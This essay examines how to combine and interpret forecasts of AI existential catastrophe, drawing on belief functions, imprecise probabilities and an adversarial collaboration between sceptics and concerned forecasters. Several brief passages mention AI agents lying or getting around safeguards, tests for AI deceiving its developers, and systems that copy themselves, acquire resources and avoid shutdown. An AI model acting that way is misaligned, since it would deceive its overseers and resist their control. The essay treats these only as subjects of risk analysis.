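*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, considers three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Someone who has neither past cases nor an established theory must rely on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasters of AI catastrophe are in this position. They call the result speculation "laundered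 through pseudo-quantification", because a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, and that a contested guess about the distant future doesn't provide one. They still favour government action on AI risk, through policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the existential risk were negligible.

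Their criticism of the numbers is hard to dismiss, since no forecaster has a record on AI catastrophes. But superforecasters have predicted wars and elections fairly well months ahead, so forecasting isn't hopeless just because the outcome depends on human behaviour. The criticism also applies to a forecast of 0.12% as much as to one of 20%, so a government can't use the weakness of the evidence as a reason to assume that the risk is small.

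### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes keeping numbers but asking for more than a probability. Lohn separates randomness, which probability handles well, from ignorance, which he considers the main kind of uncertainty about AI.

His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? There are three reasonable answers:

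- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One side in six definitely has a star, so Belief is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Two sides definitely have no star, so Plausibility is 4/6.
- **Probability**, judged from the sides already seen, is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance. When there is none, both equal the probability.

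Lohn would record an expert's view of AI catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is C ÷ (C + N). Two experts can therefore give very different probabilities even though they see equally strong evidence for catastrophe. Adapting his example to the two AI forecasts gives these figures:

| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
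|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 0.0006 | 0.0024 | 0.997 | 20% | 99.8% |
| Sceptic | 0.0006 | 0.4994 | 0.5 | 0.12% | 50.1% |

In this version, the two camps disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't think they meant this. From their stated reasons, he expects the concerned group to have a high C and the sceptics a high N. But nobody asked them, and a single probability can't distinguish the possibilities. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

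Lohn also describes ways to combine the views of experts who have independent evidence. Each method multiplies every part of one expert's view by every part of the other's. Some products are contradictory because they pair the part of one view assigned to catastrophe with the part of the other assigned to safety. Dempster's rule spreads this conflict proportionally over the remaining outcomes, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. The next table applies both rules to forecasts of 20% and 0.12%.

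| What the analyst assumes about each forecast | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is all ignorance | Either | 20.1% | 100% |
| The remainder is all certainty of safety | Dempster | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| The remainder is all certainty of safety | Yager | 0.02% | 20.1% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 4.3% | 54% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 4.2% | 55% |

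Belief varies by a factor of about a thousand depending on the assumptions about what the experts left unsaid, so the method helps little when an analyst has only the two published probabilities. The 0.03% is also lower than the sceptic's forecast. Extremising the logarithmic pool away from 50% with an exponent of 2 gives the same number and is just as hard to defend here.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give "strange and varied outcomes" and calls this an important shortcoming. For experts who have studied the same evidence, he suggests a version of logarithmic pooling, which again gives the 1.7% that this position was supposed to avoid. His two extra questions are more useful than the rules for combining the answers, because they would show whether a low forecast reflects a strong case for safety or only the lack of a case for danger.

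### Belief as a set of probabilities

Philosophers and statisticians have a different way to represent this kind of uncertainty, which they call imprecise probability. A person's belief is a set of probability functions, each of which is an ordinary, complete assignment of probabilities. For a set K and an event A, the two main quantities are

- Lower probability of A = the smallest P(A) for any P in K
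- Upper probability of A = the largest P(A) for any P in K

If K contains everything between the two forecasters' views, AI catastrophe has a lower probability of 0.12% and an upper probability of 20%. The probability of no catastrophe ranges from 80% to 99.88%, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 in each member of K.

*Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009) interprets the two ends of a probability range as betting rates. Suppose a ticket pays $1,000 if the catastrophe happens, and assume the money could be collected. Someone with a range of 0.12% to 20% would buy the ticket for up to $1.20 and sell it for $200 or more. Between those prices, she may decline to do either. Someone with a single probability of 10% would buy at any price below $100 and sell at any price above it.

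When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule updates each member of the set separately, as if it were one person's opinion. Everyone might agree, for example, that a warning sign is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and that a reassuring sign is ten times as likely if one isn't.

| | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any sign | 0.12% | 20% |
| After the warning sign | 1.2% | 71% |
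| After the reassuring sign | 0.012% | 2.4% |

The range moves in the expected direction, but the odds at the top are about 208 times the odds at the bottom in all three rows. Evidence that everyone interprets in the same way cannot change that ratio, though enough of it can settle the matter in practice by pushing the whole range close to 0% or 100%.

Some scientists' beliefs do seem to need this kind of representation. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* questions the assumption that subjective probabilities can capture what experts know. Offering bets is one way to test that assumption. A scientist might prefer betting on a coin toss to betting that climate sensitivity is above 3 °C, and also prefer the coin toss to betting that it isn't. No single probability can explain both preferences, because the probabilities of the two climate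 bets add up to 100%, so they can't both be below 50%.

CCSP supports displaying disagreement but advises against most attempts to put a range around a probability, because there is no true probability to be uncertain about. It allows an exception when two experts both say 30% but one knows the science well and the other knows little. A range lets them show how readily new information would change their minds. Since nobody knows much about the causes of an AI catastrophe, this exception probably covers most forecasts of it.

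### Building the set from experts who disagree

The simplest approach is to put each expert's probability function in the set. Lee Elkin and Gregory Wheeler defend a set-based approach in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities* (2018). They argue that a resolution should stay within the range of views that equally competent people hold and preserve any agreement among them that a fact is irrelevant. The linear pool fails the second condition, as it did when it linked pandemics to AI catastrophe. A set containing just the two forecasters' opinions creates no such link, because both forecasters treat the two events as unrelated.

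In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* (2018), Rush Stewart and Ignacio Ojea Quintana studied a larger set that contains the experts' opinions and every weighted average of them, so an analyst doesn't have to choose weights. They showed that this set satisfies several conditions that no ordinary pool can satisfy together unless it copies one expert. For the AI forecasts, the set gives 0.12% to 20% for catastrophe, whether or not the analyst splits the outcome into loss of control and misuse. After the warning sign it gives 1.2% to 71%, whether the experts update before or after the analyst forms the set. Splitting the outcome also doesn't change the result of a linear pool with fixed weights, and the order of updating and pooling doesn't change the result of a logarithmic pool.

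However, the larger set also contains the averages that link pandemics to AI. Preserving all the experts' judgments of irrelevance requires leaving the averages out, which reduces the belief to two separate points.

Sets built from surveys have a worse problem. Bayes' rule can't change a probability of exactly zero or one, so a set that includes the 0% and 100% answers from the 2023 survey will always range from 0% to 100%, whatever the evidence. To get a range that evidence can change, the analyst has to drop or adjust the most extreme answers, which requires the same kind of judgment about whom to trust as choosing weights does.

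### What a wide range can rule out

Critics object that a range covering nearly everything is useless as guidance. Kriegler and colleagues tested this by asking climate scientists about five possible tipping points, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. Of 52 participants, 43 gave lower and upper probabilities, and nine declined to give any.

The answers were extremely uncertain. About a third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, several were close to expressing complete ignorance, and different experts' ranges were widely scattered. But the answers still contained information. For warming of more than 4 °C, most of the experts gave each of the five events a minimum probability above 10%. Kriegler and colleagues calculated that the chance of triggering at least one event was at least 16% for warming of 2–4 °C and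 at least 56% for warming above 4 °C. A government could act on those minimum figures without deciding which expert was right.

The method still needed some pooling. Kriegler and colleagues averaged the experts' lower probabilities and, separately, their upper ones. To make the weights matter less, they let them vary, at the widest setting between zero and twice an equal share. Using the lowest answer from any expert instead would often have made the minimum much less informative.

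AI forecasts are less informative. Kriegler and colleagues call a risk "remote" if its upper probability is below 10% and "significant" if its lower probability is above 10%. A risk with a range from 0.12% to 20% is neither, but the range can still be enough for some decisions. The $800 billion programme that would remove one-hundredth of the risk of extinction would cost $50,000 per life saved if the risk is 20% and about $8.3 million if it is 0.12%. A government willing to pay $10 million to save a life should fund it at every probability in the range, but one with a limit of $1 million needs a further rule to decide.

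### When learning widens the range

Learning can also make imprecise probabilities less precise, an effect theorists call dilation. In the clearest cases, the range widens whatever the new evidence turns out to be.

Suppose two forecasters both give AI catastrophe a 10% chance, and both think a planned test has a 50% chance of finding that an AI system deceives its developers. The first considers deception a sign of danger, so she would raise her forecast to 18% if the test finds it and lower it to 2% if it doesn't. The second expects the discovery to frighten governments into acting in time, so he would lower his forecast to 2% if the test finds deception and raise it to 18% if it doesn't. Their forecasts are identical before the test but will range from 2% to 18% afterwards, whatever the result.

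This seems to make ignorance preferable. For someone with a single probability, free information can't make a decision worse on average. But someone with a range of probabilities could have reason to avoid the test, or even pay to avoid it, because she knows it will leave her less certain what to do.

One reply is that the range only appears to widen, because the forecasters already disagreed about what deception would mean and their shared 10% concealed it. James Joyce argued similarly in a 2010 defence of imprecise probabilities that the set of probabilities contains everything the person believes, including how different facts bear on one another, while the range for one event only summarises it. This answers the charge of irrationality fairly well. It is less comforting for a government that funds research hoping to narrow the disagreement, because the results could reveal more of it.

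### Elga's argument for sharp probabilities

Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that people who hold ranges of probabilities will pass up a guaranteed profit. His example can be adapted to the $1,000 ticket on an AI catastrophe. Suppose someone is offered the chance to buy a ticket for $50 and, a moment later, to sell an identical ticket for $60. Anyone who accepts both offers makes $10 whether or not the catastrophe happens.

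Anyone whose probability is above 5% will buy, and anyone whose probability is below 6% will sell. Every probability meets at least one of those conditions, so no one with a sharp probability rejects both offers. Someone with a range from 0.12% to 20% may reject both, because she won't pay more than $1.20 for the ticket and doesn't have to sell one for less than $200. Elga thinks rejecting both is plainly irrational when she knows in advance that both are coming.

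Defenders of ranges reply that she should evaluate the two offers as a package. The package is worth exactly $10 under every member of her set, so she should plan to accept both. Elga answers that a plan doesn't help once she has refused the first offer. What the second bet pays doesn't depend on that refusal, so it is odd if the refusal changes whether she should accept. Defenders can say that rational people stick to their plans, but this makes the theory more complicated than simply having a single probability.

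The objection matters in practice if a government considers policies one at a time, because a range makes it easy to justify whatever the government is already doing. It might refuse to start a $50 million safety programme because the risk could be as low as 0.12%, and then refuse to close an equally effective $60 million programme because the risk could be as high as 20%. Replacing the second programme with the first would have given the same protection for $10 million less.

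### Refusing a number can work like a low number

People who use a forecast have to decide how seriously to take it, even if it comes without a probability. When the team that wrote a set of emissions scenarios declined to say which were more likely, the climatologist Stephen Schneider warned that policy analysts would have to "work out the implicit probability assignments for themselves" (quoted in Morgan, *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*). Ho, Budescu and colleagues report in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* that users of such scenarios sometimes pick a few of them or assume that all are equally likely.

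For AI risk, the implicit number may well be close to zero. A cost-benefit analysis that leaves out a catastrophe because nobody can estimate it gives the same result as one that assumes it can't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt only policies that would be worthwhile even if the existential risk were negligible. A government that did this would reject every policy whose only benefit is to prevent extinction, as it would if it put the risk at zero.

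Refusing to give a single number can also lead to more aggressive policy. Lohn notes that this could happen if deep ignorance about AI produces "alarmingly large plausibility numbers." A minister who hears that catastrophe is 99.8% plausible may not realize that the figure reflects how little anyone knows. The effect of refusing therefore depends on what the minister is told instead and on who bears the burden of proof for government action.

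Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for a range of scenarios and decide in advance which events should make them reconsider. One event they suggest is AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Officials could follow this approach without a probability. But Morgan thinks scenarios create their own false confidence, because a detailed story seems more likely than a vague one and makes it harder to imagine other routes to the same outcome. He prefers to list everything that could make the outcome high or low.

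### Shared standards of evidence

One can also accept much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of policy while believing that the risk is high. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is much more worried about AI than they are and says she strongly disagrees with them about the risk, but she was more sympathetic to their essay than most people who share her concern.

Cotra compares science to a court. A court excludes rumours even when they would help a careful person guess who is guilty, because looser rules would be too easy to abuse. Science admits only certain kinds of evidence so that people with different starting assumptions and conflicting interests can agree on the results. This makes science slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and by Cotra's rough count it took about eighty years for a scientific consensus to form. She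 still thinks governments should generally hold to these standards, because relaxing them would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than well-designed AI rules.

On this view, a person can privately put the risk at 20% and still accept that a government shouldn't yet base a law on that estimate. Cotra thinks these slow standards "have a serious chance of getting us killed". AI is changing faster than researchers can study it. In 2025, for example, the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial of how AI tools affected programmers' speed. When it tried to study newer tools, some participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI.

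Morgan made a related point about climate change in 2003. Waiting for clear and complete knowledge may be a good rule for deciding which papers to publish, but a government that follows it is assuming that doing nothing does little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor can correctly answer that restricting a useful technology also does harm, but comparing the two harms requires at least a rough idea of the risk.

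Cotra hopes scientists can agree sooner this time. Researchers once argued about whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet, and those questions now have answers. She also points to thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or getting around safeguards. She doesn't expect the evidence to become as strong as the evidence that tobacco causes lung cancer, but thinks it could become strong enough to justify serious technical standards in time. That depends on whether such evidence can settle what the forecasters disagree about.

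## Why the forecasters disagree

Two forecasters may disagree about AI catastrophe because they believe different accounts of how AI will develop, because each has evidence the other lacks, or because their answers are partly guesswork. The right way to combine forecasts of 20% and 0.12% differs in each case.

### Rival models

Suppose there are two models of how AI will develop, exactly one of them is right, and each forecaster fully believes one. A decision-maker who doesn't know which is right can use the law of total probability:

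P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe if A) + P(B) × P(catastrophe if B)

If a decision-maker gives the concerned forecaster's model and the sceptic's model a 50% chance each of being right, her own forecast is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12%, or 10.06%. This is the linear pool, and the weights are her degrees of belief in the two models. If she gives the concerned model a 10% chance, her forecast is 2.1%. To reach the logarithmic pool's 1.7%, she would have to give it about 8%.

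Morgan objected that an average of rival models may represent nobody's judgment. In this derivation, the average represents the decision-maker's judgment, which neither forecaster has to share. But the formula works only if the two models cover every possibility. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that both are wrong, she also needs a probability of catastrophe for that case, which she can't get from the two forecasts.

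### Separate evidence

Now suppose both forecasters started from the same prior probability, and each then found a different piece of evidence. Call the strength of a piece of evidence the number of times more probable it is if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't. Bayes' rule then gives each forecaster's odds:

Forecaster's odds = prior odds × strength of her evidence

If the two pieces are independent once we know whether a catastrophe is coming, someone who had both would multiply the prior odds by both strengths. Each strength equals that forecaster's odds divided by the prior odds, so

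Combined odds = (first forecaster's odds × second forecaster's odds) ÷ prior odds

With a 5% prior, the concerned forecaster's evidence must have multiplied the odds by 4.75, and the sceptic's must have divided them by about 44. Together they divide the odds by about nine, which gives a combined probability of 0.57%. With a 1% prior, the concerned forecaster's evidence must have multiplied the odds by about 25 and the sceptic's must have divided them by about eight, which gives 2.9%. A lower prior gives a higher combined probability because the concerned forecaster must have found stronger evidence to reach 20%.

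This formula is the logarithmic pool extremised away from the shared prior with an exponent of 2, the number of forecasters.

### Noise

Guessing adds random error to forecasts. If an error is as likely to multiply the odds by some factor as to divide them by it, the logarithmic pool is a sensible way to average the errors out. Forecasts are harder to combine when they answer different questions. If one forecaster counts a comfortable but powerless future as a catastrophe and another counts only extinction, 20% and 0.12% could both be right, and no pooling rule will combine them into an answer to either question.

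| Why the forecasts differ | Further assumption | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models | Each has a 50% chance of being right | 10.1% |
| Rival models | The concerned model has a 10% chance | 2.1% |
| Separate evidence | Shared prior of 5% | 0.57% |
| Separate evidence | Shared prior of 1% | 2.9% |
| Random error in the odds | Both forecasters are equally reliable | 1.7% |

### Eight weeks of argument

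The best evidence on which case applies to AI comes from the adversarial collaboration that produced these two forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives a full account of it, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the earlier tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They debated on a private forum, and moderators ran about 35 one-hour video calls between members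 of opposite sides.

| | Median at the start | Range at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Most of the movement was on the concerned side, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so they were reacting to the news rather than to the sceptics. Among the sceptics, five people raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

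This stubbornness also appears in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that among scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

Some critics of the earlier tournament suspected that the two sides didn't understand each other. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by asking everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each side's summary of the other's case mostly matched what the other side had written. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's argument that humanity survives only if many things go right. This may be the most important argument to have missed, because it reverses the sceptics' own reasoning.

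The forecasts barely moved, which makes separate evidence less likely to be the main explanation. If two sides shared a 1% prior and then told each other everything they knew, both should end at 2.9%, but the final medians were 20% and 0.12%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with identical priors can't disagree if they have common knowledge of each other's probabilities and rationality. The participants had seen one another's forecasts for weeks, so at least one of the theorem's other conditions must have failed. Its critics find identical priors the least realistic condition. Some evidence, such as a researcher's feel for how AI systems behave, is also hard to put into words. That could account for part of the gap, but hardly for odds that still differed by a factor of 208.

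### What would change their minds

The project mainly looked for cruxes, here meaning events before 2030 that would change people's forecasts for 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then spent ten minutes on each of 33 ideas, and about an hour on each of four questions that looked especially useful. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and how high they would put the risk if it happened.

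The strongest crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this crux with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Forecast of catastrophe | Chance that evaluators find these abilities | Forecast if they do | Forecast if they don't |
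|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap | 22.7 points | | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

The gap grows if evaluators find the abilities and shrinks if they don't. To calculate the expected gap, the researchers used a 22% probability that evaluators would find them, a compromise based on the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds. Using the rounded figures in the table, the expected gap falls by about one point, to 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, report a fall of 5.35%, to 21.48 points.

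Even this small gain depends on the compromise probability. Yael can't expect the answer to lower her forecast, since 31.5% of 30.5% plus 68.5% of 19.4% is the 22.9% she started with. Her forecast falls on average only if the finding is less likely than she thinks. So the pair doesn't expect their forecasts to converge on a midpoint. They will most likely move toward agreement if there is no finding by 2030 and the concerned side becomes slightly less worried.

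A low forecast also limits how much anyone can expect a crux to raise it. A forecaster at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to learning something that would raise her forecast to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. The median sceptic would have moved to 1% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance, while the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

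Many popular topics of debate were useless as cruxes. Neither group's median forecast depended on whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year to 2030, or on whether the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release.

The forecasters have different models of how economic growth relates to AI risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance, and the median sceptic 2%, to the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070. When the researchers asked what such growth would mean, ten of the 22 participants said it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought that an AI powerful enough to cause a boom would also be dangerous, while others thought a boom would show that people had learned to control it.

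Each group also expected to learn most from whether people on its own side changed their minds. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median forecast in the concerned group would fall from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their forecasts at all. Participants presumably trusted people on their own side, but not those on the other, to change their minds only for good reasons.

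### Nearer agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more closely when the researchers asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period: AI causing human extinction, halving the world's population, or lowering average wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
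| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group therefore gave a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes over the whole thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. These forecasts are so close that the linear and logarithmic pools both give 35%, so the choice between them no longer matters.

Widening the list of harms brings the groups' forecasts closer together than extending the period does, so the groups disagree about more than timing. Their medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of 167. For the wider list of harms, the medians differ by a factor of less than five by 2100 and 1.3 over a thousand years. The sceptics found it fairly plausible that AI would do terrible damage this century, but not that the damage would be close to total. One of them said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

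Part of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the median year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". The sceptics thought some important tasks would need people for a long time and robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

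### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement wasn't specifically about AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that AI will kill everyone, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that humans will go on living safely beside something much more intelligent.

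One concerned participant described the two habits of reasoning as "default-success" and "default-failure". A sceptic assumes success by default and lists what would have to go wrong. If a catastrophe requires five independent things to happen and each has a 30% chance, its probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. A concerned forecaster assumes failure by default and lists what would have to go right. If survival requires three independent things and each has a 90% chance, its probability is 0.9³, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe. These numbers are invented, but they show how people can make moderate-sounding judgments at every step and still end up as far apart as the two groups did, mostly because they chose different lists.

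The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, such as the one for instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The sceptics wanted to see AI systems actually behave this way. They thought that such theoretical arguments had often failed in the past, and that people would react to early signs of danger.

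Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what to make of this. One suggested that the concerned side has to use long arguments because it is predicting a break with the past, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that failing to persuade smart people with good forecasting records strongly suggests an argument is weak. A third wondered whether the concerned participants reason this way about other subjects or only about AI, which could be special pleading. Nobody has tested that, although the researchers would like to.

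Rival models explain all this better than separate evidence does, but there are clearly more than two models. The sceptics' final forecasts ranged from one in a million to one in fifty, a factor of 20,000, and the closest members of opposite groups ended at 2% and 2.4%. People on the same side also disagreed about which events would be bad signs. The law of total probability works for any number of models, but a decision-maker who uses one median from each side is assuming that everyone on that side shares the same model.

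### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Another explanation is that experts who worry less haven't read much about AI safety. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. The more familiar people were with the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, thought that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of everyone else.

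Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, ten people at most, and most of them came from the fellowship in which Field did the research. They knew the vocabulary and were worried, which alone would produce some correlation. As in the 2023 survey, people may also have learned about the subject because they were already worried.

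In an experiment within the survey, Field gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. None changed participants' views by a statistically significant amount. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the adversarial collaboration was a stronger one. Its sceptics read a long series of essays on AI risk, and most also questioned specialists in seminars, yet their median forecast ended at 0.12%. Ignorance may explain why some AI researchers give low numbers, but it doesn't explain why the superforecasters do.

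Field's finding that opinions came in clusters is more useful here. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think people could switch them off and that the risks were overstated. Others expected AI systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. This is roughly what one would expect if most experts reason from one of a few broad pictures of what AI is.

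### How much is guesswork

Wording can change people's answers by more than the whole gap between sceptics and concerned experts. The organisers of the 2022 tournament first asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, they gave examples of very unlikely events before asking for the answer as odds, and the median fell to about one in 15 million. They changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show whether the examples or the odds format mattered more. Either way, most of these people can't have had a settled probability in mind.

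Some forecasters may be easier to sway than others. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected the effect to be smaller in the tournament because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the employee acknowledged that researchers have barely studied how people forecast very small probabilities. Among AI researchers, different wordings changed the average forecast by only a factor of about two.

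Still, the adversarial collaboration shows that committed forecasters guess too. One question asked participants how they would judge the risk of existential catastrophe if AI killed people in two separate incidents before 2030, the second much deadlier than the first. When they had ten minutes to answer, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. The median was 17% when they had an hour, which was below the group's usual forecast, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

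Incentives do little to discourage guessing. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* quotes a comment about Metaculus users who joked about betting on survival because no one would be around to lose points if they were wrong.

Guesswork therefore probably explains much of the difference between forecasts of one in a million and one in a thousand, because few people have practice telling such small probabilities apart. It explains the gap between the groups poorly. Random errors would have produced a mix of high and low forecasts in both groups, but almost every concerned participant's forecast stayed far higher than almost every sceptic's through two months of reconsidering.

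### Who becomes an expert, and who answers

Suppose 10,000 computer scientists hear the same argument that AI could cause human extinction. Their temperaments determine whether they find it convincing, and the 200 most worried go to work on AI safety. A survey of AI safety researchers would then find high forecasts and a good deal of agreement, even though these 200 knew no more than the other 9,800 when they changed jobs. They may have learned a lot since then, but their forecasts alone can't show how much of their concern came from the work and how much led them to it. The same process makes well-informed sceptics scarce, because people who doubt the danger rarely spend a career studying it.

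Experts may also have personal reasons to favor high or low estimates. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are some of the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%. People who build AI for a living have the opposite incentive. In Field's survey, respondents from industry averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while safety researchers averaged 1.57.

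Selection is easiest to see when respondents choose themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. After the event, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, compared with a median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The questions differed, and the event may have persuaded some people, but an event about a book with that title would not attract a cross-section of opinion.

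This matters most to someone who accepts that the disagreement is mainly about rival models. The weights in a linear pool should then reflect how likely each model is to be right, but an equally weighted pool of individuals weights each model by how many forecasters hold it. The adversarial collaboration had 11 people on each side because its organisers invited 11. If they had invited 18 sceptics and four concerned researchers, and everyone had given the median forecast for their side, the pool would have been 3.7% instead of 10.1%, even though nobody's reasons had changed. Most of the project's questions resolve by 2030 and will show which side's view of AI's near future was more accurate. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should change anyone's view of the risk by 2100.

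## Whether short-run accuracy carries over to long-run risk

Weighting forecasters by track record makes sense for AI catastrophe only if people who forecast the next few years well are also good at forecasting the rest of the century. Nobody can check that directly before 2100, but researchers can check whether the most accurate forecasters so far give similar estimates of the long-run risk. In the largest test to date, those forecasters did not give similar estimates.

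### What the superforecasters' record covers

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions from US intelligence agencies, such as whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports results from more than 400 such questions over four years. The superforecasting programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower (better) than those of rival research teams, an official comparison group, and a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

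The organisers chose events that their question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, because events outside that range reveal little about who forecasts well. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, though they say nobody knows how quickly.

Arithmetic based on their illustrative figures shows why rare events are harder. If both groups set their alarm thresholds to catch half of all real threats, superforecasters would also raise an alarm for 16% of the threats that come to nothing, and ordinary forecasters for 31%. When half of all possible threats are real, 76% of the superforecasters' alarms are correct, compared with 62% of the ordinary forecasters'. When only one in a thousand is real, about one superforecaster alarm in 320 is correct, compared with one ordinary alarm in 620. The superforecasters' alarms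 are still about twice as likely to be correct, but a government would have trouble acting on either group's.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in the abstract of their research proposal, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that better forecasting methods may help only over one to five years. The same doubt applies to AI forecasting systems. They match top humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers don't yet know how far that success extends to other kinds of questions.

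### Thirty-eight resolved questions

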